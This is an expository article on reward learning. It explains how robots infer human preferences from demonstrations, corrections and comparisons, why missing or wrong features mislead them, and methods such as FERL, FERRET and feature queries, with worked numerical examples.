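# Learning human objectives when the relevant features must be discovered

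## Rewards, features and what reward learning assumes

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what a person wants from their feedback. The older approach is to write the goal as a scoring rule and let the machine search for behaviour that scores well. That works for chess but works badly for "carry my coffee the way I like it carried" or "write a helpful answer", because nobody can write the rule. In reward learning, people instead demonstrate what they want, correct the machine or choose between options, and an algorithm looks for a scoring rule that would explain what they did.

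A reward function is a scoring rule that gives each outcome or behaviour a number, with higher numbers for those that are more wanted. Most reward functions use features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, such as the height of a cup or its distance from a laptop. An algorithm can only learn preferences about features it has, and this limit causes most of the difficulty.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes three forms of feedback that a person can give when teaching a robot arm to attach a chair leg. In a demonstration, the person guides the arm by hand through the whole task. In a correction, the person pushes or twists the arm while it is moving by itself, to fix the part that is going wrong. In a preference comparison, the person watches the robot's attempts and says which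 was better. Comparisons are also the usual feedback for language models, where a person reads two responses to the same request and picks one. A reward model is a neural network trained on human feedback to score behaviour or text.

### The linear reward

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, use this one for a robot's motion:

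R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ)

A trajectory ξ is the sequence of states the robot passes through. Φ(ξ) is a list of n feature totals, which the robot computes by measuring each feature in every state and adding up the results. θ is a list of weights, one per feature, and the dot product θ · Φ(ξ) multiplies each total by its weight and adds the products. A weight is positive if the person wants more of that feature and negative if they want less.

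In the standard set-up, a designer fixes Φ in advance and the learner uses the feedback only to find θ. When the feedback consists of demonstrations, this is called inverse reinforcement learning.

### Modelling a fallible teacher

People don't demonstrate perfectly. If an algorithm assumed they did, one clumsy movement would rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is the Boltzmann model, which treats people as noisily rational: they can do anything, but better behaviour is more likely. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, give it in this form:

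P(ξ | θ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′))

The left side is the probability that a person with weights θ demonstrates trajectory ξ. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have demonstrated, and becomes an integral for continuous motion. β sets how rational the person is. At β = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best one.

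Doubling every weight and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot tell from demonstrations alone whether a person is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) avoid this ambiguity in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by fixing the length of the weight vector θ at 1.

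With only two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the same formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference in reward between A and B. If the rewards are equal, the model predicts that people choose A 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, this rises to about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to about 95%.

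With a linear reward, the difference R(A) − R(B) in this formula becomes θ · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)), so the prediction depends on the two options only through their features. If A and B have identical feature totals, the predicted probability of choosing A is 50% for any weights θ, even if a person picks A all hundred times they are asked.

Demonstrations go through the same bottleneck. Fitting θ under the Boltzmann model with β fixed means adjusting the weights until the model's expected feature totals match those in the demonstrations. For a method called apprenticeship learning, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) shows that a robot can do nearly as well as the expert by matching feature totals, without finding the expert's true weights. The gap in reward between robot and expert is θ · (difference in their average feature totals), so if θ has length at most 1 and the totals differ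 by at most ε, the gap is at most ε.

However, the guarantee assumes that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the listed features and, less obviously, that those features are scaled correctly. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) gives a counterexample in which the feature totals match to within ε but, under a different scaling, the robot's performance falls arbitrarily far below the expert's. If a feature is measured in kilometres but the person cares about differences of centimetres, a numerically small mismatch can be disastrous.

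### Why a short list of features saves so much feedback

Losey and colleagues ran a user study in which a robot arm carried a cup and each task was described by just two features, the speed of the motion and one other, such as distance from a laptop. One weight was enough to capture each task. Ten people taught the robot by pushing the arm during a 15-second motion. In a simulated version, the robot learned to keep away from the laptop after four corrections and then followed the preferred path by itself. The learned weight also applies in places where the person gave no correction. If someone pushes the robot closer to one table, a heavier weight on "close to a table" brings it closer to the next table as well.

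For a similar arm, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues train a baseline that learns from raw states, which consist of 27 coordinates (the positions of the joints and objects) plus the orientation of the hand. This baseline, a neural network with two layers of 128 units, has roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers, while the two-feature robot had one. Many settings of those numbers fit any handful of demonstrations. A single demonstration of carrying the cup around the laptop fits a person who wants the laptop safe, one who wants the cup upright, and one who simply likes curved paths. Only more demonstrations, from varied starting points and with the objects moved, can separate these possibilities. Without that variety, the learned reward may work near the demonstrations and go wrong elsewhere.

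A short list of features speeds up learning by ruling out most reward functions before the person has done anything, but it may also rule out the person's actual reward.

### A cup, a laptop and the wrong lesson

Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a table, and its planned path runs straight over a laptop. It has two features: height (the cup's height above the table, in metres) and tilt (how far the cup leans from upright). It measures both at five points along the path. Its current weights are 0 for height and −1 for tilt, so it rates all paths that keep the cup upright equally and takes the straight one.

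A person worried about the laptop pushes the arm sideways. The arm is awkward to push, so it also sinks a little. The algorithm spreads the push smoothly along the path and compares the result with the original plan. The planned heights were 0.30 at all five points, a total of 1.50. The new heights are 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, a total of 1.30. The cup stays upright on both paths, so total tilt is 0 for each.

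The update rule of Losey and colleagues is

new θ = old θ + α(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

where ξ_R is the robot's path, ξ_H is the path after the human's push, and α is a step size, here 2. That gives:

- height: 0 + 2 × (1.30 − 1.50) = −0.4
- tilt: −1 + 2 × (0 − 0) = −1

These are rewards, where higher is better, so a weight of −0.4 on height favors staying low. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues use costs, where lower is better, and put a minus sign before α. In their version, the same preference gives height a weight of +0.4.

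The robot now scores its options again, all with the cup upright:

| Path | Height total | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop, as planned | 1.50 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Around the laptop at the planned height | 1.50 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Around the laptop, lower (the pushed path) | 1.30 | 0 | −0.52 |
| Straight over the laptop, dipping to 0.10 m | 1.00 | 0 | −0.40 |

The winning route passes directly over the laptop, closer to it than before. The robot has learned "stay low", and no push can teach it "avoid the laptop", because the two routes at equal height get equal scores under every choice of weights. If the person had pushed perfectly sideways, both differences would have been zero and the robot would have learned nothing.

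A third feature could measure closeness to the laptop, defined as 0.30 m minus the horizontal distance, with a minimum of zero. If this feature totals 0.60 on the planned path and 0 on the pushed one, the same push changes its weight from 0 to 2 × (0 − 0.60) = −1.2. The reward for the low path over the laptop then drops to −0.40 − 0.72 = −1.12, well below the pushed path's −0.52.

The accidental −0.4 on height remains. Losey and colleagues handle such accidents by updating only the feature that changed most, here the laptop. In a simulation where a noisy person kept nudging the wrong feature, this cut the average number of time steps that needed correcting from 5.24 to 3.56. But it doesn't help when the laptop feature is missing, because height is then the feature that changed most.

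Real robot arms make the same mistake. When Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot a feature for distance from the table but none for the cup's angle, pushes meant to keep the cup upright changed the weight on table distance, and the arm began to oscillate. They also asked 12 people to show a robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot only had features for efficiency, the table and the laptop. Some demonstrations happened to stay clear of the laptop too, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. When demonstrations went straight past the laptop, the same algorithm rightly had little confidence in any explanation. Whether a robot can detect that a feature is missing can therefore depend on where the person happens to stand.

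### Three ways a feature set can be wrong

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a paper on robots that revise their features when a person objects in plain language, distinguishes three faults in a feature set. The set can lack a relevant feature, like the laptop above. It can include an irrelevant one, such as the distance to a bowl that doesn't matter to the person. Or it can hold a feature at the wrong level of generality. A robot told not to spill coffee on a laptop may track only laptops and then carry the coffee over a phone, when the person meant electronics. A feature can also be too general, since a robot that keeps its distance from "objects" will struggle to put a cup on a saucer.

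These faults do different amounts of damage. The paper's grid-world tests scored behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An earlier method that can only add features scored 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature, 0.95 when it was an irrelevant feature, and 0.59 when it was a feature that was too narrow. These figures are weak evidence because the tests used a small world and simulated expert demonstrations, but the ordering makes sense. Given enough varied feedback, a learner can push the weight of an irrelevant feature towards zero, but no weight can widen a narrow feature. With little feedback, an irrelevant feature can do more harm because the learner may give it weight by accident, as happened with height.

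In practice the faults are hard to tell apart. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that trained with a vase standing on the laptop. If the laptop then moves and the vase stays put, it is unclear whether the learned feature should follow the laptop or remain with the vase. A robot that treats every such failure as a missing feature will keep adding features, which gives it more chances to fit coincidences.

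A feature can even have the right name but be defined by the wrong formula. The table feature in the 2020 experiments summed the cup's distance from the table at every point along the path, so the ideal path dropped to the tabletop immediately and stayed close to it. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the algorithm treated them as poor demonstrators.

### Where features come from

A designer can supply the features before learning starts. People or algorithms can also discover features that have names. For example, a person might teach a robot "distance from the laptop" through feature traces (motions along which the feature steadily falls), or a language model might propose it. Report-writers and engineers can inspect, debate and remove such features. A neural network can also form its own features during training. These are patterns of internal numbers that help it predict human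 choices, and they need not match any word. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed over 100 robotics papers to assess how well a robot's features match a person's, which they call representation alignment. They concluded that more structure improves the match but always requires more human effort.

Early methods relied on designers to supply the features. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), assumed an expert whose reward is a linear combination of known features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), kept the features and added the noisy model of behaviour that became standard. Other early work tried to build features automatically. In 2007 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues trained regression trees to tell expert from non-expert trajectories,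 and in 2010 Sergey Levine and colleagues built new features as logical combinations of simpler ones. Both methods still needed a person to write the basic components. According to Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, the 2007 method also coped poorly with non-expert teachers, and the 2010 method did not suit continuous states.

Deep inverse reinforcement learning, which the groups of Markus Wulfmeier and Chelsea Finn developed around 2016, replaced hand-chosen features with a neural network trained to compute reward from raw states. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained such a network on people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) later applied this method to language models. People compare responses, a reward model is fitted to their choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry model, and the language model is then trained to produce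 responses that score well. The reward model is typically a black box whose score does not break down into named features. It still has features, in the sense that its score depends on what its inner layers compute, but nobody chose or listed them.

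## Detecting a missing feature and teaching it by hand

A robot with no laptop feature cannot learn to avoid the laptop, but it can sometimes detect that its features are not enough. Standard methods never check for this. Even a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability for every possible weighting of its features, only compares the weightings with each other. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the weighting that best explains a push gains probability even when every weighting explains it badly.

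In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed a check based on effort. Pushing a robot arm takes effort, so a person who wants the cup it holds nearer the table will push roughly straight down. If they push hard sideways and the cup also sinks a little, they probably meant to correct something else, "or possibly nothing at all".

### Turning wasted effort into a confidence score

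The check reuses β, the number in the Boltzmann model that sets how reliably people choose the best behaviour. Most methods fix β in advance, but in 2020 Bobu and colleagues estimated it from the person's input. If a person looks almost random under every weighting of the features, Bobu and colleagues assume that the features leave out what the person cares about, although the person could really be that erratic.

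With demonstrations, the robot has time to do the full calculation. It considers 19 weightings of its three features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100, and each demonstration updates the probability of all 171 combinations. The probability concentrates on the right weighting at a high β if the robot has the feature that matters, and spreads across all the weightings at the lowest β if it doesn't. The robot flags a missing feature when, for every weighting, the most probable β is below a threshold.

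A push needs a response while the arm is still moving, so for corrections the 2020 paper uses a shortcut:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u_H‖² − ‖u*‖²))

β̂ is the estimate of β. The person's push, u_H, is a list of torques, one per joint, and ‖u_H‖² is its squared size. u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, which the robot finds with a standard optimiser. k is the number of torques (seven for a seven-joint arm), and λ sets how much people mind effort. The difference in the denominator is the effort that the person wasted, as far as the known features are concerned. The more they wasted, the lower the confidence.

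Suppose people can push a simplified arm in only two directions, so k = 2, and λ is 1. Someone pushes it 4 units sideways, away from the laptop, and accidentally 1 unit down. The squared size of the push is 16 + 1 = 17. If the robot only has a height feature, a push of 1 unit straight down would have had the same effect, and its squared size is 1. The difference, 16, is wasted effort, so the confidence is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If someone who wants the cup lower pushes 1 unit down and slips 0.3 units sideways, the wasted effort is only 0.09, and the confidence is about 11.

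The robot calculates this separately for each feature because people often change several at once. If it had a laptop feature, the first push would score 1 on that feature, since the robot would count only the accidental downward part as waste.

These numbers depend on λ and on the units of force, so they mean little until calibrated. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a robot arm once each time it carried a cup, to correct its distance from the table, its distance from their body or the cup's angle. They then replayed the recordings with different features on the robot's list, so that the same push counted as explained in one replay and unexplained in another. Confidence was significantly higher for explained pushes, where it varied widely, than for unexplained ones, where it clustered near zero (F(1,521) = 9.9, p = 0.0017).

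From these recordings the robot can estimate the probability p that its features explain a new push. It then scales the usual update by p:

new θ = old θ + αp(Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

At p = 1 this is the ordinary rule, and at p = 0 the robot ignores the push.

In a second study, 12 people corrected an arm that carried the cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. In those tasks, the scaled rule left the path's features significantly closer to the desired ones than the ordinary rule did (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, the two rules did about equally well. People noticed less unintended learning with the scaled rule (p = 0.0046), but they didn't think the robot was any better at doing the task the way they wanted (p = 0.35). This is unsurprising, since a robot that ignores a push meant to correct the cup's angle keeps carrying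 the cup at the wrong angle.

### Clumsy teachers and misleading coincidences

If the person who pushed 4 units sideways and 1 unit down had only wanted the cup lower but was standing at an awkward angle, the confidence would still be 0.06. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

A little clumsiness in the demonstrations can have a large effect on the estimate. In one test, 12 people showed a robot that already had a laptop feature how to avoid a laptop. Ten of the demonstrations gave high confidence on their own, and for a particularly good one the most probable β was 100, the highest value available. With all 12 together, the most probable β fell to about 1 because two people had passed too close to the laptop. The robot still found the right weighting, but with a badly chosen confidence threshold it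 would have wrongly concluded that a feature was missing.

More data usually helps with this problem. When people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table, the feature's odd formula made single demonstrations look poor, and the robot couldn't clearly identify the preference from just one, though it could from all 12.

Coincidences are harder to handle because they raise confidence. In the earlier example, where people kept the cup away from their bodies, a path that also avoided the laptop misled the robot. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, including those that went straight past the laptop, confidence dropped, but the laptop explanation stayed slightly ahead of the others. If all 12 had happened to avoid the laptop, the robot would have become more certain of the wrong answer.

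The problem gets worse as the feature set grows, because more features mean more ways to explain any push. A neural network that computes reward from raw states can fit almost any single correction, so its confidence would rarely drop. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem, which only a lot of varied feedback can reduce. They tested the method on simple motion tasks with a handful of features, where it should work best.

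Other researchers have applied the same idea to different kinds of input. In shared autonomy, a robot guesses what a person is steering towards and helps them get there. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), the robot hands back control when none of the goals it knows can explain the steering, then watches and learns the new goal. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) uses a different signal, how much a feature varies from one demonstration to the next.

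### Teaching a feature with traces

A robot that has detected a missing feature could ask for full demonstrations and learn a reward from raw states, but this again requires large amounts of varied data. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) instead proposed asking the person to teach only the feature. Its method, FERL, stops the robot arm when confidence falls below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments) and asks the person for feature traces.

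A feature trace is a sequence of states along which the feature's value steadily decreases. To teach closeness to the laptop, the person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and drags it away until the distance feels safe. They repeat this in several directions and from several heights. They don't have to give the feature a numerical value, which people do unreliably. The traces also cover states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those right above the laptop.

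FERL then trains a small neural network, φ, that takes in the robot's state and outputs the value of the feature. The first part of the training uses the order of the states. For any two states s and s′ in the same trace, with s earlier, the network should give s the higher value. FERL models this with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the feature in place of the reward:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

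The ordering loss is the sum of −log P(s ≻ s′) over all such pairs, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. If the network gives the earlier state a value of 1 and the later state 0, the probability is 0.73 and the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the values are reversed, the pair adds 1.31. Because the formula uses probabilities, a brief wobble towards the laptop does little harm.

Order alone is not enough, since the network could let one trace fall from 1 to 0.8 and another from 0.3 to 0. Both would be in the right order, but the feature would depend on which way the person happened to drag the arm. FERL therefore adds a second loss, which ties the starts of all the traces together and does the same for the ends. For each pair of starts, and each pair of ends, it adds

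−log P(s ≻ s′) − log P(s′ ≻ s)

This is smallest, at 1.39, when the two states have equal values. If they differ by 1, it rises to 1.63.

Ten traces provide thousands of comparisons. Bobu and colleagues report an average trace length of 31 states in the 2022 version of the work. A trace of that length contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 4,650. There are also 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, which makes 90 equivalence pairs. To keep the ordered pairs from outweighing these, the researchers included each equivalence pair five times and multiplied the second loss by ten, which gives the 90 pairs a total weight of about 4,500. However, the 4,650 comparisons still come from ten movements of one arm. If all ten went in the same direction, the network would have no evidence about the other side of the laptop.

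Some features are hard to demonstrate with a trace that runs from their highest value to their lowest. For these, the person can label the start or end of the trace with a percentage, such as 50% where the feature is at half its maximum strength.

After the lesson, FERL adds the new feature to the list with a weight of zero and returns to the push that led it to detect the missing feature. The robot recalculates the feature totals, including the laptop feature, for its planned path and the pushed path, then applies the ordinary update to whichever feature changed most. In the coffee example, this would give the laptop feature the weight of −1.2 worked out earlier. The robot then replans its path and carries on. The person doesn't need to push again because the robot can now use the new feature to interpret the original push.

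FERL can also start with no features. In this offline version, the person teaches each feature in turn and then gives a few demonstrations to set the weights.

### How good are the learned features?

Bobu and colleagues tested FERL on an arm with seven joints and six features:

- the hand's height above the table
- whether the cup is upright
- closeness to a laptop
- closeness to a laptop in a place where it never stood during training
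- closeness to a person, with a wider margin in front of them than at their sides
- being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them

An expert taught the features, and each learned feature was then compared with the true formula at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. The table and laptop features were accurate after only four traces, and more traces improved most of the others. For the last feature, the network learned the general shape but not the detail.

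The researchers had more trouble with the inputs. The robot's raw state combines 27 position coordinates with nine numbers for the orientation of the hand. They found it "surprisingly difficult" to train on positions and orientations together, because the two tend to change together as the arm moves. With only ten traces, the network can learn to use the angle of the hand instead of the distance to the laptop. This problem most affected the features for closeness to a person and for the relocated laptop.

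For the main experiments, the researchers gave the network only positions or only orientations, depending on the feature. They also tried to automate this choice by training one network on each kind of input with half of the traces and keeping the one that did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, but the feature got worse whenever it picked the wrong ones. The two-object feature had a similar problem even with the 27 coordinates alone. When the researchers cut these to the nine that mattered (the positions of the hand and the two objects), the network also learned the fine detail.

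With FERL, a designer doesn't have to write a formula for "close to the laptop", but may still have to decide which measurements the formula could depend on.

### Do the features lead to better rewards?

The baseline was deep inverse reinforcement learning from full demonstrations. In the online tests, the robot started with two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The baseline also received the two known features, and the researchers chose informative demonstrations for it. These demonstrations averaged 61 states, about twice the length of the traces.

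The table gives the results. The last column, calculated from the reported F statistics, is the share of the variation in scores that the choice of method explains, after excluding variation explained by the other factors in each analysis.

| Test | Who taught the features | Measure | Result | Share due to method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, one missing feature | Expert | Error in the reward | FERL better, F(1,595) = 335.5 | 36% |
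| Online, one missing feature | Expert | Quality of the robot's paths | FERL better, F(1,596) = 15.0 | 2% |
| Online, one missing feature | Novices | Error in the reward | FERL better, F(1,62) = 41.2 | 40% |
| Offline, one to three features | Expert | Error in the reward | FERL better, F(1,535) = 148.8 | 22% |
| Offline, two or three features | Expert | Quality of the robot's paths | FERL better, F(1,397) = 5.7 | 1% |
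| Offline, one to three features | Novices | Error in the reward | No significant difference | – |

FERL learned much more accurate rewards, but the robot's paths improved far less consistently. One likely reason is that a reward can be wrong in many places that a sensible path never visits. The offline result for paths is weaker than it looks, because the difference was significant only when the researchers left out the easiest of the three tasks, where the reward depended only on height above the table.

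Most of the expert results also come from repeated training runs on samples of the same traces. They are good evidence that FERL makes better use of that expert's traces, but they provide little evidence of how much teachers differ.

The evidence on other teachers comes from 12 people aged 18 to 30, all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they taught a simulated arm by dragging it with a mouse. After ten minutes of practice, each gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were far better than untrained networks, and their errors didn't differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096). With so few people, that isn't strong evidence that they taught as well as the expert. Several said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found them hard to produce with a mouse.

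When the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' features were good enough for FERL to beat the baseline, even though the baseline had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. FERL lost this advantage when the novices' features had to make up the whole reward. Errors in several features add up, and the weights can't correct them. The researchers partly blame the simulator and expect better results on a real arm, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

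The study also didn't test whether people can identify the missing feature themselves. The researchers told them which feature to teach and showed them a picture of it. In practice, someone who has just pushed a robot arm away because it felt wrong would first have to work out what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues note that people may not know how to give traces for something as abstract as comfort, and that traces are awkward for features that switch on suddenly, such as a hard limit.

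### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A trace can also be ambiguous. Dragging the arm away from the laptop also changes the arm's posture and its distance from the table's edge, and if a cup stands next to the laptop, the arm moves away from that too. More traces in the same scene may not help. Some preferences don't involve the arm at all, such as wanting a cup on the table kept away from the laptop.

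*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person change the scene. In a virtual version of the room, the person moves the laptop while the robot replays the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path never change, so none of them can explain the edit. The person can also change the objects themselves, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

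The method, FERRET, trains on these edits much as FERL trains on traces. While FERL's network receives a list of coordinates, FERRET's "relational" model receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as open, fragile or hot, along with the attributes of whatever the robot is carrying. One small network scores every object, and the feature's value is based on a soft maximum of the scores, so the highest-scoring object counts most. Since only relative positions matter, moving the laptop 10 cm to the left has the same effect as moving the hand 10 cm to the right, so the model can learn from either kind of lesson.

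Ngui and colleagues also built two graph models, which learn the relations by passing information between the hand, the objects and the objects' corners. They can represent relations between two objects, such as an open cup next to a laptop.

The first test was to avoid a laptop. All the models, including FERL, learned this from arm traces, although one of the graph models needed more data. With scene edits, FERL picked out only small areas above the laptop, and the graph models marked far too wide an area as dangerous. The relational model learned much the same feature from arm traces and scene edits.

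In the second test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop during teaching, and the laptop was somewhere else during testing. Every model failed when taught with arm traces, learning to avoid the place where the laptop and cup had been. When taught with edits that moved the laptop away, the relational model learned something close to the true feature, while the graph models again marked too wide an area and FERL failed to connect the feature with the laptop. This is the best evidence for editing the scene, because the relational model failed with arm traces but succeeded with edits.

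The third test used a conditional preference: avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not a closed one. The researchers gave arm traces with the open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with the closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. FERL had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The two graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup, which Ngui and colleagues take as a sign that graph models are better at learning how a feature depends on an object's attributes. This test used only arm traces, so the improvement over FERL came from the richer description of the scene and not from editing it.

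These are early results. The researchers made all the traces and edits themselves and repeated each test with five random seeds. They have yet to run a user study, so it isn't clear whether people would find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging the room. An edit can be ambiguous, since moving the laptop away from the robot's path may also move it away from the cup. FERRET could learn the rule about open cups only because the researchers had put "open" on its list of attributes. They hope to replace that list with descriptions that a network learns from data.

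## Asking people which features matter

Teaching a robot a new feature takes about ten traces, and the effort is wasted if the robot already has the feature and only its weight is wrong. In that case, asking a person about the feature may be enough. A feature query is a question about a feature, such as whether it matters or which of two options is better on it. The answer gives information about one term in the reward, whereas a comparison of whole behaviours only reveals which has the higher total.

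*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares feature queries with two other kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right. In a demonstration query, the robot moves its hand to a new starting position and asks the person to show it the task from there.

To find out what human learners ask, Cakmak and Thomaz showed 12 people two videos of each of four tasks, such as an abstract version of making a sandwich, and let them ask as many questions as they liked. They asked roughly 41 questions each, of which 82% were feature queries, 14% label queries and 4% demonstration queries. Most of the feature queries were yes/no questions about whether a feature mattered, had to have a certain value, or could have a certain value.

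In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda, then answered two questions about each skill. Thirteen ranked the feature queries as the smartest, though ten found the label queries easiest to answer. Feature queries took 7 seconds to answer on average, compared with 3 seconds for label queries and 24 for demonstration queries.

The questions were scripted, each question type was used with only one skill, and no algorithm learned from the answers. The experiment therefore shows how people react to such questions but not how much a robot gains from them. It also revealed a problem with yes/no answers. One person couldn't say whether the robot could pour from different heights, because "it depended".

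### Adding "why?" to a comparison

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) adds feature queries to reward learning. The learner models how someone wants a car to drive as a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. The person watches two simulated drives, picks the better one, and says which feature was most responsible for the choice.

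The learner handles the choice with the Bradley–Terry model. For the reason, it uses a similar formula:

P(person names feature f | θ) = exp(β′ θ_f |Δ_f|) / Σ exp(β′ θᵢ |Δᵢ|)

Δ_f is the difference between the two drives' totals for feature f, the sum runs over all the features, and β′ sets how reliably people name the right feature. People are likely to name a feature if it has a large weight and the drives differ a lot on it. The formula only makes sense if no weight is negative, since a large negative weight would make an important feature an unlikely answer. Features therefore need to be defined so that more is better.

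The learner multiplies the probability of the choice by the probability of the reason and uses the product to update its belief in each possible weighting.

Suppose a robot shows someone two ways of carrying coffee. Path A scores 1 higher than path B on clearance from the laptop, 1 higher on steadiness and 1 lower on speed. The robot assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of four possible weightings, and β and β′ are both 1. The person prefers A and says clearance was the deciding feature.

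| Weights (clearance, steadiness, speed) | Before | After the choice of A | After the reason as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only clearance (2, 0, 0) | 25% | 33.7% | 66.4% |
| Only steadiness (0, 2, 0) | 25% | 33.7% | 9.0% |
| Only speed (0, 0, 2) | 25% | 4.6% | 1.2% |
| All equally (1, 1, 1) | 25% | 28.0% | 23.4% |

The choice makes "only speed" unlikely but leaves the other three weightings plausible. "Only clearance" and "only steadiness" both predict that the person picks A 88% of the time, so repeating the comparison would never tell them apart. The reason the person gives can, because someone who only cares about clearance names clearance with probability e² / (e² + 2), or 79%, while someone who only cares about steadiness names clearance 11% of the time.

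A second comparison, between paths that differ only in clearance, would also have helped. Enough well-chosen comparisons could reveal anything a feature query does, so feature queries mostly reduce the number of comparisons needed. That reduction can be large. A comparison has two possible answers, so it provides at most 1 bit of information. Also asking the person to choose among seven features raises the number of possible answers to 14 and the maximum to 3.8 bits.

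Basu and colleagues first tested this on simulated people with 20 different sets of true weights. Given the same number of queries (up to 40), the learner that also asked for reasons put more probability on the true weights and chose better drives, even when the simulated people made mistakes.

In a small pilot with real people, asking for reasons also seemed to make their choices more reliable. The estimated β rose from 1.6 to 5.65, which means that when the rewards of two drives differ by 0.5, people pick the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. Thinking about reasons may have helped, but the algorithm also selected pairs of drives that differed on only a few features, which are easier to compare.

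Learning improved when simulated people could answer "I don't know" if several features mattered about equally. Oddly, the improvement disappeared when the researchers built this behaviour into the algorithm's model of people. For one set of weights, the probability of the truth after 40 queries was 0.012 without the option, 0.016 with it, and 0.003 when the algorithm's model also included it. The researchers suspect that their rule for choosing queries works badly with the more realistic model.

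In the main user study, ten students answered 20 queries of each kind about their own driving preferences. They then compared the two resulting drives in ten new situations and chose the one learned with feature queries 74% of the time. This is encouraging because nobody had told the students what to prefer. But the sample was small, and giving a reason takes more effort than making a plain comparison, so the study doesn't show how well plain comparisons would have done with the same amount of effort.

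### Learning from what people leave out

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to learn more from each comparison. Its main example is choosing mushrooms, which have six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell.

The first addition is to ask about the features one at a time. After choosing between mushrooms a and b, the person says which has the better colour, which has the better shape, and so on. The learned reward is a sum with one part per feature, so the algorithm can apply the Bradley–Terry model to colour alone, then to shape alone, and so on. The feature-level loss is the sum of −log P over all the person's answers about features, where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Training minimises a mixture of this and the usual loss for whole mushrooms:

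total loss = (1 − μ) × comparison loss + μ × feature loss

The researchers tried several values of μ and found that 0.5 worked best.

The second addition, the "pragmatic" part, is based on how listeners also draw inferences from what a speaker doesn't mention. If someone says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape, the algorithm infers that height didn't matter. That person should make the same choice if the two mushrooms' heights were swapped, so the algorithm adds the swapped pair to the training data with the same label. If the preferred mushroom was 1 cm taller in the original pair, it is 1 cm shorter in the new one. Any reward for height that helps explain one pair makes the other harder to explain, so training pushes that reward towards zero.

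The algorithm does this for every combination of unmentioned features. If the mushrooms differ on all six features and the person mentions one, the other five produce 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra pairs. If the person mentions three, there are seven extra pairs, and if they mention all six, there are none. So the method should help most when few features matter, and Peng and colleagues confirmed this with simulated people. The combined method learned an accurate reward from the fewest comparisons, especially when only one feature mattered, and plain comparisons did worst.

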